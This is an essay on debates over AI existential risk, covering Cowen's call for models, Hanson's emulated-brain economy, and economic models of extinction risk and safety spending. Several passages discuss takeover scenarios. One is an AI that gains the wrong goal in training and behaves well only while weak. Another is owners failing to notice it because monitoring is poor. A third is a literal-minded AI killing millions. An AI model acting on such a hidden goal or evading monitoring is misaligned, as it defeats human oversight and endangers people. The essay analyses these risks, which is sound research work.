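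One reader objected that an AI would stay hidden until it was sure of winning, so even detecting it would be a contest of intelligence. In the comments on another copy, *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, one reader thought life is so much more complex than chess that even a small advantage in intelligence would probably be decisive. Another replied that complexity can make intelligence less useful, since a genius could hardly forecast next year's weather better than anyone else. Both views are plausible, and anyone modeling a takeover would have to decide which of its tasks resemble chess and which resemble forecasting the weather.

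### What verbal arguments leave out

This is close to Cowen's complaint. In the EconTalk passages that *Tyler Cowen’s challenge to develop an ‘actual mathematical model’ for AI X-Risk* reprints, he invited people worried about AI risk to "join the discourse of science" by showing their assumptions. Elsewhere in the interview, he said they write very long pieces online that "stack arguments vertically" and make people more anxious.

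Verbal arguments can hide assumptions. One forum reader compared two things that improve themselves. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the material for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, which turns code into a program, can also rebuild itself a little better each time, but nobody expects it to take over the world. The term "recursive self-improvement" describes both. If each round adds 10 percent, fifty rounds multiply performance by about 117. If the first round adds 10 percent and each later gain is half the previous one, the total gain never exceeds about 21 percent.

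Words can also obscure whether the steps of an argument are joined by "and" or by "or". Cowen's image of a vertical stack implies "and", as does Carlsmith's product of six probabilities. A commenter on *Tyler Cowen’s challenge* thought this form unsuited to the risk. If there are several independent routes to catastrophe, the probability of at least one is

$$P=1-\prod_i(1-p_i)$$

If ten independent routes to catastrophe each have a 10 percent chance, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 percent. Mowshowitz has something like this in mind when he calls his conclusion robust. But his routes share some premises, such as that the AI is far more capable than people and pursues an ambitious goal. If the shared premises have a 20 percent chance of being true, the total chance of catastrophe through these routes cannot exceed 20 percent, however many there are.

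An essay is also hard to correct one piece at a time. Mowshowitz takes detailed stories of sudden takeover seriously, but says his worry does not depend on them. He may be right, but a critic who refuted one of the stories could not tell how far Mowshowitz's estimate should fall, whereas with an equation the critic could change one number and recalculate the estimate.

The best reply to the demand for data is still the comparison with ground sloths and chimpanzees, but its author chose a story that came true. Similar stories about the ancestors of elephants, dolphins or parrots would have been false. Parts of the true story were also testable in principle, such as whether a weak animal with a weapon can kill a strong one.

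Another forum reader suggested using models for the technical questions about AI risk and other methods for the political ones. Physicists have equations for nuclear fission but none for whether a government will decide to build a bomb, and people who study nuclear war use expert judgement for the second question. Some people worried about AI risk accepted Cowen's demand outright. *A basic economics style model of AI existential risk* is aimed mainly at sceptics with a background in economics, and Basil Halperin commented on a draft.

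### The objection that modelling is premature

Others thought both sides wanted too much precision. The commenter who accused modellers of a "pretense of knowledge" pointed out that nobody knew which technical paths AI would take, whether they would lead to human-level AI, or what goals such a system would have at first and later. The commenter thought a model would be even less useful than the dispute over whether the risk is 1, 10 or 99 percent, and preferred to explore the technology and make researchers alert to its dangers.

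*Red teaming existential risk from AI* raises a related doubt about policy. It cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's research on forecasting as evidence that experts tend to overestimate risks from their own field and that forecasts quickly lose accuracy as they reach further ahead. Insurers can price a risk because they have base rates, but the base rate of human extinction is zero, and no one would be alive to record any other figure. The essay concedes that the zero rate is only mild comfort.

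The objection is strong against a single number, including Alexander's 33 percent, but much weaker against models that only make an argument's logic explicit. The calculation about China above uses invented figures and can't settle what a government should do, but it shows which two quantities the government would need to estimate.

### What each side would accept as evidence

Forum readers opened a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly agree by 15 October 2023 that someone had developed an "actual mathematical model". They had to use his agreement as the test because, although he wanted a model tested against data, he had not specified which data it should fit or how closely.

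Alexander asked for less, only a probability and the reasons for it. A good argument for one reference class over another would have answered his complaint about base rates. The commenter who thought modelling was premature wanted to learn from experience with the systems.

Mowshowitz wanted arguments about how very capable AI would work, and a method of controlling it that at least might succeed. Good behaviour by current systems would do little to reassure him, because he expects today's safety measures to fail suddenly at the worst possible moment. He may be right, but this expectation means that years of safe operation would hardly count against his view. Both men would learn more from repeated tests of whether the same safety measures keep working as systems become more capable. The tests would give Cowen data to compare with a model's predictions, and if the measures kept working over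 a wide range of capability, that would be some evidence against the sudden failure Mowshowitz expects.

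## Hanson's alternative: emulated brains, and AI as descendants

Long before Cowen asked for a model of AI doom, Hanson was working out a different future. He assumes that one technology, the emulated brain or em, works, and applies ordinary economics to the result. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) outlined this future, and *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016) fills in the detail. In the latter, he expects cheap ems "within perhaps a century".

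### From one brain to a workforce

Hanson starts from the idea that designing a mind from scratch may be extremely hard. In a talk about the book, he described asking AI researchers with at least 20 years' experience how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10 percent of the way to human level, and at that rate getting all the way there would take two to four centuries. Copying a mind might be quicker. A programmer can move software to a new machine without understanding how the software works, as long as he understands the language it is written in.

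In *Economics Of The Singularity* (IEEE Spectrum, 2008), Hanson explained that engineers would first scan a brain finely enough to record the type and location of every part of every neuron. They would also need a model of how each type of part turns incoming signals into outgoing ones. A computer would then run these models together, connected to a robotic or virtual body. If the scan and models were good enough, the emulated brain, or em, would respond to any situation much as the original person would, even though nobody understands how the brain as a whole produces thought.

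The first em might cost many billions of dollars, but Hanson guessed that the first copy might cost millions and the millionth only thousands. A copy needs no childhood or schooling, so it can start work at once.

### Why wages fall

Hanson's own example is a contract lawyer, and some invented numbers show how the mechanism works. Suppose clients spend $100 million a year on contract lawyers whatever the price, and 1,000 human lawyers earn $100,000 each. One of them becomes an em. Each copy of her costs $10,000 a year to run, including repayments on the loan that bought its hardware. With N lawyers in the trade, the wage is

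$$w=\frac{\$100{,}000{,}000}{N}$$

| Lawyers | Yearly wage | Gain from one more copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $100,000 | $90,000 |
| 2,000 | $50,000 | $40,000 |
| 5,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| 10,000 | $10,000 | none |

Copying continues until there are 10,000 lawyers and the wage equals the cost of running an em. Humans who need more than $10,000 a year have to find other work or income. If clients later spend ten times as much, there will be ten times as many copies at the same wage. If hardware gets cheaper, the wage falls too. For this to happen, only one competent lawyer has to think such a life worth living, and most of the profession could then be copies of her.

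Earlier machines mostly had the opposite effect. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson used a formal growth model to explain the difference. While computers do only a few jobs, they make the remaining human work more valuable, and wages rise. Once they can do most jobs, they can replace people faster than they help them, and wages can fall along with the price of computers. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early ems would have poor bodies.

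### An economy that doubles in weeks

Cheap copying also removes a brake on growth, as Hanson explains in *Brain Emulation Economies* (2015). Factories can build machines quickly, but the supply of skilled workers grows slowly, so each extra machine adds less than the one before. A standard production function shows how much this matters:

$$Y=K^{1/3}L^{2/3}$$

Here Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Doubling capital alone raises output by only 26 percent. If factories can make ems as fast as machines, labour doubles along with capital, and output doubles too.

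Hanson thinks such an economy might double every month or faster, compared with about every 15 years now. The production function alone does not imply growth that fast. An economy that reinvests a share s of its output, and whose capital is worth v months of output, grows at a rate of s/v per month. Even if it reinvested everything, it could double monthly only if its capital were worth less than about six weeks of output. Today's rich countries have capital worth several years of output. In the IEEE Spectrum article, Hanson estimated that making workers on demand could double or quadruple growth rates. He expected the rest of the increase to come from falling computer prices and faster innovation, and he based the doubling time of a week to a month on the size of the earlier jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. The fall in wages is therefore much better supported than the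 monthly doubling.

### What happens to ordinary people

Hanson expects most humans to retire and live on investments. Owners of land and shares would see their wealth grow about as fast as the economy. If the economy doubled every month, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Someone who owns nothing would have no wealth to grow, and most people's main asset is their ability to work, which would lose its value.

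In the Afflictor interview *A Few Places Will Let Ems Go Wild*, Hanson stressed that humans need to buy assets in advance. His 1994 paper suggests letting people exchange part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. If politicians feel they must act, he would have them tax ems and compensate the losers, because a ban would only move the technology to another country. Caplan disagrees with much of the book, but on the economics site Econlib he reported near-complete agreement with Hanson that wages would fall to subsistence for humans and machines alike, and that humans would still consume far more than that.

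### Law and property among ems

Hanson doesn't expect this world to end in a takeover, and his argument doesn't depend on ems being kind. He argues that people rarely band together to kill and rob others because the law punishes it, and because those who start one such revolution may be victims of the next. Short people could in principle kill all the tall ones, but other groups might then do the same to them. He expects similar restraints on ems, who would belong to many rival firms and families and would all depend on courts and lenders.

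He advises people to trade with ems, live among them and leave them free. Enslaving them would provoke revolt and earn their owners almost nothing. In the example above, an enslaved lawyer does $10,000 worth of work a year and costs $10,000 to run.

Hanson's scenario makes the comparison with short and tall people less reassuring. His ems may run hundreds of times faster than humans, have bodies a few millimetres high, and live in cities where most humans can't afford the rent. Retired humans would not be their colleagues or neighbours. In 1994 he observed that violence is more common between groups that live apart and differ in culture, as ems and humans largely would.

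### Clans, selection and short-lived institutions

Copying might also make it easier to organise a revolution. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes clans of billions or even trillions of ems, descended from about 1,000 scanned people. Hanson accepted in 1994 that some families of copies might be very loyal and centralise their decisions. He also thought the first few dozen ems might fill almost every kind of job. If 24 clans of equal size did all the work, 13 clan leaders could form a majority, and they could reach an agreement much more easily than billions of strangers could.

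He replies that copies diverge. He says twins differ more when they grow up together than apart, and he expects members of a million-copy family to try even harder to be different. This reply is only partly convincing, because copies with different tastes may still trust one another on questions of power.

Caplan (Econlib, 2016) disputed the assumption that ems would behave like ordinary people. He argued that employers who could choose whom to copy would pick the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. Much of the book's detail would then be wrong, since Hanson infers what ems do from what typical humans do. Hanson had himself described this selection in *If Uploads Come First*, where he expected lenders to seek out people with extreme and pliable values, and surviving ems to treat the deletion of a recent copy like forgetting a party after drinking too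 much. Docile workers might make revolt less likely, but a clan that cares so little about dying would be a formidable army.

The weakest part of the scenario is the assumption that humans keep their property. Suppose the risk of losing it depends on how much society changes, and each doubling of the economy brings a 1 percent chance that someone confiscates human wealth. At today's pace of growth, a family faces a risk of about 2 percent over 30 years. In an economy that doubles monthly, the risk reaches 21 percent in two years. Hanson concedes the point in *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, an April 2023 post on his blog Overcoming Bias, where he says that hopes of a peaceful retirement are "far from assured" if a decade brings a thousand years' worth of cultural change.

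The em economy might also be brief. Hanson wrote in 1994 that it would end once someone built human-level AI at a competitive price or learned to redesign brains, and that he could see little beyond that point. He also said it might still feel long to those inside it. An em running 260 times faster than a human, a speed he considered in that paper, would live through more than five centuries in two calendar years, but humans hoping to retire on their investments would still experience only two years.

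### Where brain emulation stands

Ems have not arrived first. In his 2008 article, Hanson cited a model of about 10,000 neurons from a rat's cortex as impressive progress. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a map of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues used that map to build a simulation, which correctly predicted many of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, about 600,000 times as many as the fly's.

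Such a map, called a connectome, is only part of what emulation requires. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli, Maximilian Schons and colleagues, divides the work into recording a brain's activity, mapping its structure and simulating it. The wiring alone does not show how strong each connection is or how it changes with learning. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, and decades later still had no simulation that reproduced everything the worm does.

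Meanwhile, machine learning produced useful general-purpose software without scanning brains. Hanson wrote in 2023 that chatbots roughly pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. His estimate of two to four centuries for ordinary software now looks far too long, which counts against him in any assessment of his debate with Yudkowsky.

The wage argument still holds, because it requires only a worker that firms can copy cheaply. The argument about motives holds less well, because an em inherits the desires of a real person, whereas a language model learns to imitate what people write. One forum reader suggested that language models might fill the role of ems anyway, since they borrow so much from humans. But they might resemble humans more in how they talk than in what they would do with power.

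### Hanson's position in 2023

Hanson (2023) restated his view in *AI risk, again*, a post of 3 March, after ChatGPT had alarmed many people. He expected the shift to much faster growth to take about a decade, which he thought was long enough for ordinary testing to reveal alignment problems. He compared AI systems to large organisations, which are already "super-intelligences" relative to one person, but which competition keeps tolerable. He also doubted that early work on control would help much, since nobody in 1500 could have prepared for the weapons and companies of the twentieth century.

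Six weeks later, in Quillette's *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (2023), Hanson sorted the fears by how reasonable he found them. He took sudden mass unemployment seriously. He thought people who own neither AIs nor the land, energy and hardware that AIs need could lose most of their wealth, and that without enough charity most humans might starve. He proposed "robots-took-most-jobs insurance", which would pay out only in that event, from a worldwide portfolio of the assets that had risen in value. He also accepted that AIs might slowly come to own most things and run civilisation, even if they never broke a law.

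Part of that drift could come from agency rents, the extra income that managers take when owners can't see what they are doing. Some people fear that these rents would grow with the gap in intelligence between AIs and their owners. Hanson replied that the economic literature doesn't support this, but that literature is almost entirely about human agents, so the lack of support is weak evidence about very large gaps.

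His estimate for a sudden takeover by one self-improving AI was "much less than one percent". His reason, in the extracts from the essay that Panickssery (2023) posted on a forum and in the March post, is that the story needs too many unlikely things to be true together:

1. An AI finds a way of improving itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
2. The method works on a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through many orders of magnitude.
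3. Rival projects don't get hold of it during the explosion.
4. The system manages its own enormous internal coordination problems.
5. It acts as an agent with plans of its own, where most software is a tool.
6. Its goals change radically as it grows.
7. Owners who test and monitor a very profitable system fail to notice, or fail to stop it.

If each had a probability of 50 percent given the ones before it, the probability of all seven holding would be slightly less than 1 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 21 percent. Vasco Grilo, commenting on Panickssery's post, pointed out that sudden progress and broad self-improvement tend to go together, which makes the higher conditional probabilities more plausible for those items. The sixth item is also stricter than the warnings require, because a system could acquire the wrong goal in training and behave well only while it was weak, without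 ever changing its goal.

The list also covers only disasters in which a single system outgrows the rest of the world. Another commenter, Geoffrey Miller, imagined a different kind, in which a government in a crisis orders an AI to cripple an enemy's infrastructure. The AI kills millions by following its orders too literally, and the enemy retaliates in kind.

Liron Shapira answered the March post point by point in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*. He objected mainly to predicting how fast AI would take off from earlier jumps in economic growth. He argued that anyone judging whether a very large nuclear bomb could kill everyone would look at what the bomb does, not at the history of economic growth. He thought a superintelligent AI could build its own economy without waiting for the human one. A commenter objected that Shapira was using the AI's later brilliance to explain why its owners had missed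 its early growth. Another replied that the AI would not need to be brilliant to go unnoticed, because developers had no good measure of dangerous abilities and nothing that would automatically halt a training run. This reply bears directly on Hanson's seventh assumption, and companies can make it less true by monitoring better.

### AIs as descendants

A moral argument underlies Hanson's low estimate. He calls AIs our "mind children" and accuses people who fear them of "othering", treating them as a hostile out-group because they are different. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, he argues that our descendants would have values we dislike even if nobody ever built an AI, and that some of us might live to meet them. His reasons are that cultures are very malleable and have changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to rise more than fiftyfold within a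 century or so. He asks whether it matters so much that one kind of descendant comes from "metal and math" and the other from sex and parenting.

Carlsmith replied in January 2024. He rejects the charge of prejudice because Yudkowsky and similar thinkers readily care about the welfare of digital minds. He adds that some differences do justify fear, such as a neighbour's willingness to murder. The dispute is therefore about whether AIs would be more dangerous than future humans, and Hanson gives two arguments that they would not be.

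Hanson's first reason is that AIs would resemble us, because companies will shape them to fill human jobs and the law will restrain them. Carlsmith thinks this needs more argument. A system trained to fit into the economy need not share human values, just as an employee can do excellent work for an employer he despises. And laws that protect humans may no longer restrain AIs once AIs hold most of the physical power. This is harder for Hanson to answer because he thinks people obey the law to avoid punishment, and punishment requires someone strong enough to impose it.

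Hanson's other ground is that future humans would differ from us more than we suppose. Carlsmith thinks this point is important and uncomfortable, but that it supports a different conclusion. If even purely human descendants would create a world that we would find worthless after full reflection, people who care about the future have a reason to influence it more, not less. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks did not fix our values. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone is glad of the process that produced them, and that a race of beings devoted to maximising suffering would be glad too. He would ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would approve of how values changed. If Aristotle could be persuaded that slavery is wrong, preserving it would have been a mistake by his own standards. Hanson can't easily defend the change in values this way, because he denies that reasoning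 had much to do with it.

Carlsmith still shares some of Hanson's unease about controlling what later generations value, but the comparison with human descendants cannot by itself show that the danger from AI is small. If human descendants and AI both threaten the people alive at the time, that is a reason to worry about both, and the threat from AI could come much sooner.

One reader thought Carlsmith had overlooked Hanson's separate argument that clever people could defeat everyone else if they united but don't see themselves as a group, and that AIs might not either. Another reader answered that without many reliably aligned AIs, humans could fare much the same whether or not the AIs united, because rival AIs would protect human property only while some of them gained from it.

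## Growth models that include human extinction

A few economists have included human extinction in their models. In all of these models, the modeller supplies the probability of extinction, and the equations don't explain how an AI would escape control or how likely that is. The model shows what a society should do if the supplied figure is right. This falls short of the tested mechanism Cowen wanted, but it does answer how much danger the benefits of AI would justify, a question he and his critics argued about mostly in words.

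Jones built the model that much of the later work refers back to. He lectured on it for the online seminar Markus’ Academy (2023) on 26 May 2023, the same month Cowen told EconTalk that nobody had done a single model. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), a working paper from that November, set out the model in full, and *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024.

### Comparing wealth with survival

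Jones needs to measure wealth and survival in the same unit. American estimates put the value of a 40-year-old's life at about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or roughly six times what an average American consumes. He then needs to know how much people gain from becoming richer, and for this he uses a standard utility function:

$$u(c)=\bar u+\log c\quad(\gamma=1),\qquad u(c)=\bar u+\frac{c^{1-\gamma}}{1-\gamma}\quad(\gamma>1)$$

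Here c is consumption as a multiple of today's average, γ is risk aversion, and death has a utility of zero. The constant ū reflects how much people value being alive at all. If a year of life is worth six times annual consumption, ū is 6 when γ is 1 (log utility) and 7 when γ is 2.

A simplified gamble, which is an illustration and not one of Jones's own cases, shows what γ does. Suppose AI kills everyone with probability p, and otherwise multiplies everyone's consumption by 50 for good. Utility today is 6, so the gamble is worth taking if

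$$(1-p)\,u(50)>6$$

With log utility, u(50) is 6 + 3.91 = 9.91, and people should accept a risk of extinction of up to about 39 percent. With γ = 2, u(50) is 7 − 0.02 = 6.98, and the limit is about 14 percent. Infinite consumption would barely raise this limit, because utility can never exceed 7. Log utility has no such ceiling, so a large enough rise in consumption would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds that implication unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. But economists estimate γ from ordinary choices about work, saving and insurance, and have not observed people choosing whether to risk extinction for a fiftyfold rise in income.

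### Jones's own figures

In his first model, a society decides how many years to run an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year and carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He considers risks of 1 and 2 percent, which he calls "completely made up". Extinction would destroy something worth six times consumption, so at a 1 percent risk, the expected loss from another year of AI equals 6 percent of consumption. This is less than the 10 percent gain, so the society keeps running the AI. At a 2 percent risk, the expected loss is 12 percent, and the society should stop at once.

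At the lower risk, the society keeps going until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. With log utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the total risk of extinction reaches about one in three. With γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster as people get richer, so the society stops after four and a half years, when people are 57 percent richer and the total risk has reached 4 percent.

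In the second model, the only risk of extinction comes at the moment when people adopt AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. The table shows the highest extinction risk worth accepting.

| What AI brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 percent growth, death rate halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
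| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Infinite consumption, death rate halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ = 2, infinite consumption justifies only half the risk it would in the illustration above, because in Jones's model people who refuse AI still get richer every year.

Longer lives change the results far more than extra wealth does. Extra wealth loses value as people get richer, as a second car is worth less than the first, while a second century of life is worth about as much as the first if people don't discount it heavily. Jones says mortality and extinction are "in the same units". This result assumes that only the dangerous AI can halve the death rate. If narrower medical software could achieve much of that reduction, people could have it without risking extinction, and the limits would move back towards those in the first row.

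Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because extinction would forfeit an enormous future. If AI also halves the death rate, Jones finds a case in which a risk of 90 percent is acceptable even with γ = 3. The figure is so high partly because he holds the birth rate constant, so longer lives make the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling the lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

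A reader commenting on *Chad Jones paper modeling AI and x risk vs growth* complained that Jones had left out digital people and the vast future that extinction would destroy. The low-discount case partly accounts for that future. Jones also notes that his planner treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population, while many people think the first is worse. If they are right, all the limits in the table should be lower.

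### A much stricter answer

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, allow for disasters that come later. They break the probability of doom into four parts. Transformative AI arrives with probability p₁ and takes over the main decisions with probability p₂. It is misaligned from the start with probability p₃. If it isn't, it may still be unable to correct its goals when they turn out to be wrong, which has probability p₄. So

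$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2\,[\,p_3+(1-p_3)\,p_4\,]$$

If all four probabilities are 50 percent, the total is 19 percent. The total is similar, about 20 percent, if AI is certain to arrive, has a 30 percent chance of taking over and a 30 percent chance of being misaligned, and p₄ is 50 percent. In the first case there is an even chance that nothing much happens, while in the second humans probably stay in charge of a very capable technology. Growiec and Prettner stress that such values are only their own illustrations.

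They describe several ways a takeover could end in doom. The AI might not value people at all. It might pursue a measure of human consumption that is too narrow, leaving out something vital such as oxygen, or too wide, including something deadly. The side effects of very fast growth might accumulate unnoticed. Or the AI might stop working, leaving people unable to run an economy they no longer understand.

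They mainly compare 30 percent growth after a takeover with 1.75 percent without one, at a discount rate of 3 percent. With γ = 1.5, which they consider realistic, society should accept an immediate extinction risk of no more than 0.28 percent. The limit is 45 percent with log utility and about one in 87,000 with γ = 2. If extinction were certain to follow a takeover, then with γ = 1.5 it would have to be at least 196 years away for the extra growth to be worth it. If AI brought a yearly extinction risk that rose with the logarithm of consumption, society should essentially never accept it.

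These limits are far lower than Jones's, and risk aversion is only part of the reason. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at the level of consumption where people can barely survive, and their results imply that present consumption is about 47,000 times that level. A year of life is then worth about 430 times a year's consumption with γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 times with γ = 2, compared with six times in Jones's model. Nobody's behaviour suggests values this high. Replacing the 430 with Jones's six, and changing nothing else, raises the limit at γ = 1.5 from 0.28 percent to about 16 percent.

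Growiec and Prettner also tie the growth explosion to a takeover, because they think slow human decisions would otherwise hold the economy back. Their account allows for somewhat faster growth from AI that people still control, but the comparison leaves this out. Including it would make the gamble less attractive, so the omission works against their cautious conclusion.

### How much to spend on safety

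People may be able to reduce the risk before deciding whether to accept it. According to a newspaper column in DT Next, Jones at first thought that how much to spend on reducing it was "too open-ended to be usefully addressed by standard economics". Gilson (2026) reports in an article for Stanford's business school that Jones had two dangers in mind. Someone might use AI to make a supervirus, or AI itself might behave like a superintelligent alien that wipes people out, perhaps without malice.

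Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year's GDP per head, or about 5 percent of GDP a year if spread over two decades. In most of the cases he models, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year to reduce the risk is justified even when he gives no weight to future generations.

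Five percent is the most it would be worth spending to remove the whole risk. Halving a 1 percent risk would be worth half as much, and research that didn't reduce the risk would be worth nothing, however great the danger. The best amount therefore depends on how much spending reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. A newsletter's summary of the paper, *preventing the terminator scenario*, puts the best amount at 5.9 percent of GDP if spending is less effective than in the main case, and 29.5 percent if people also value their descendants' lives.

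Jones compares this with COVID-19, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in economic activity in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent. The comparison shows that a rich country will bear such a cost when it believes in the danger, but not that the money would be as well spent on AI. Staying at home clearly reduces infections, whereas researchers don't yet know which safety work would prevent a loss of control. COVID also killed mostly older people, so $10 million per life probably overstates the value of the lives the lockdowns protected.

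Growiec and Prettner reach a much larger figure. Even with log utility, they find that people should give up 87.5 percent of consumption every year to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. Using Jones's value of life lowers this only to about 80 percent. But the economy in their model grows by 30 percent a year, so people who gave up seven eighths of their consumption would be back at today's level within seven years. The figure is therefore a poor guide to what a government could spend now. Their claim that actual spending is far too low is better supported, since they cite an estimate that work on catastrophic risks from AI received only about $50 million in 2020.

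This conclusion doesn't require any special concern for the far future. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They add that basing the case on the interests of all future generations would mean calling for extreme sacrifices that no democratic government could impose.

### Whether standing still is safe

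In Jones's models, a society that refuses AI faces no risk of extinction. Philip Trammell, an economist, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who became an investor, dispute this assumption in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They thank Cowen, among others, for comments. They consider technology in general, including nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and argue that faster growth can make extinction less likely.

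Suppose each level of technology A has its own yearly risk δ(A). The total risk is the sum of these yearly risks over all the time spent at each level:

$$X=\int_{A_0}^{\infty}\frac{\delta(A)}{\dot A}\,dA,\qquad P(\text{survival})=e^{-X}$$

If a dangerous period lasts 50 years at a risk of 0.2 percent a year, the chance of extinction is 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast and the period lasts only 25 years, the chance falls to 4.9 percent. If progress stops halfway, the risk stays at 0.2 percent a year indefinitely, and the chance of extinction approaches 100 percent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine repeatedly sending the world back to 1924. The risk that year was perhaps low, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again each time.

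Faster growth reduces total risk in this model only if the danger eventually fades, and their second argument gives a reason why it might. Let society consume a share x of what it could produce and give up the rest for safety. The yearly risk is then

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},\qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\ \beta>1$$

Better technology raises the risk, and consuming less lowers it. With β = 2, halving consumption cuts the risk to a quarter. A poor society will not give up consumption to reduce the risk, but a rich one will, because it gains little from extra consumption and has more to lose. Risk can therefore rise and later fall as a country gets richer, as some kinds of pollution have. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve.

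The argument is weaker when the danger comes from taking a step rather than from the time spent afterwards. If training a new kind of AI carries a 10 percent risk each time, doing it sooner leaves the risk at 10 percent, and never doing it avoids the risk. Much of the concern about AI catastrophe is about this kind of risk, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner call transition risk. They accept that speed has an ambiguous effect on it. They also assume that all technologies speed up together. If only AI sped up, it could advance faster than work on alignment, and they give an example in which safety measures arrive on a fixed schedule and faster technology makes extinction certain.

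A commenter on *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* doubted that hurrying makes sense if the world is still fairly safe and a very dangerous period lies ahead. Whether it does depends on how far ahead people look. If that period carries a total risk of 50 percent, and staying put carries 0.01 percent a year, a society could stay put for about 6,900 years before its total risk reached 50 percent. Commenters on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, so wealth alone may not lead them to spend on safety. The 2024 paper does allow that sufficiently extreme policy failures could reverse its conclusion.

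In a newer version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Their point changes the gamble described earlier only moderately. If life without AI carries a 0.1 percent annual extinction risk that AI would remove, and people discount the future at 2 percent, the acceptable risk from AI rises from 14 to 18 percent with γ = 2.

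### Using time to reduce the risk

Jones mentions that it may be best to wait until AI is safer, but he doesn't model a delay. In the same gamble, if adopting AI now carries a 10 percent risk and adopting it after more safety research carries 5 percent, then at a discount rate of 2 percent a delay of almost 8 years is worthwhile with log utility, and one of 40 years with γ = 2. *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, a forum post that adds a pause to Jones's model, has a correction from August 2025 for a code error that had hidden cases in which a pause is the best choice.

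These delays are based on the assumption that the research works. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) treats whether it works as the central unknown. Gan imagines a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay no advance by more than a year, since a rival could otherwise catch up. The lab divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable, and doing safety research.

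In Gan's main scenario, development takes 18 months at full speed and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Without new safety knowledge, the danger by the end of development would be 57 times the ceiling, so research would have to halve it almost six times. If the lab put all its computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, or about 17 months in all, and the deadline allows 30 months. The lab therefore could not keep both promises if safety research were less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes.

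Gan proposes doing the safety research first and then catching up. Because computing power quadruples every year, a lab that starts a year late needs only an eighth of its computers, instead of half, to repeat the original path, and can use the rest for safety. If research is just productive enough for this plan to fulfill both promises, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose all the value they would have received in the first two years, which brings their total loss over five years to 13 percent.

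The regulator needs only a lower limit on how well safety research works, which is easier to defend than an exact figure. But Gan says nobody has measured how much this research reduces risk, and the 8 percent still depends on the AI Futures Project's estimates. The model also treats the rival only as a fixed deadline, whereas a real rival might speed up or agree to slow down. Among the other 2026 work Gan cites, Koh and Sanguanmoo study speed limits that adjust as society learns about a technology's dangers, and Fudenberg and Koh model the race itself.

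### If nobody knows the probability

If people must take a gamble now or never, only the average probability matters. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 21 percent. The average, 11 percent, is below the 14 percent limit in the illustration with γ = 2, so people should accept. But if they could learn the true risk first, they would accept at 1 percent and refuse at 21 percent, which would more than double their expected gain. Cowen's uncertainty is thus a reason to fund research before taking an irreversible step, provided that waiting is possible and the research can tell the two cases apart.

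The models also give advice to people who hold very different views. Growiec and Prettner list estimates of doom that include 0.38 percent from "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, and more than 80 percent from Hendrycks. The first is below every limit in Jones's top row and the second is above them all, so neither side needs to settle the value of γ. Carlsmith's figure of more than 10 percent, if it stays below 35, is acceptable with log utility and much too high with γ = 2. (These estimates cover different periods and kinds of catastrophe, so the comparison is rough.)

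If someone thinks γ is about 2, expects AI to bring 10 percent growth but not longer lives, and wants to go ahead, they are acting as if the risk of extinction were below 5 percent, even if they refuse to name a probability. A model can't establish whether the risk is that low, but it shows how low the risk must be for Cowen's policy to make sense.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

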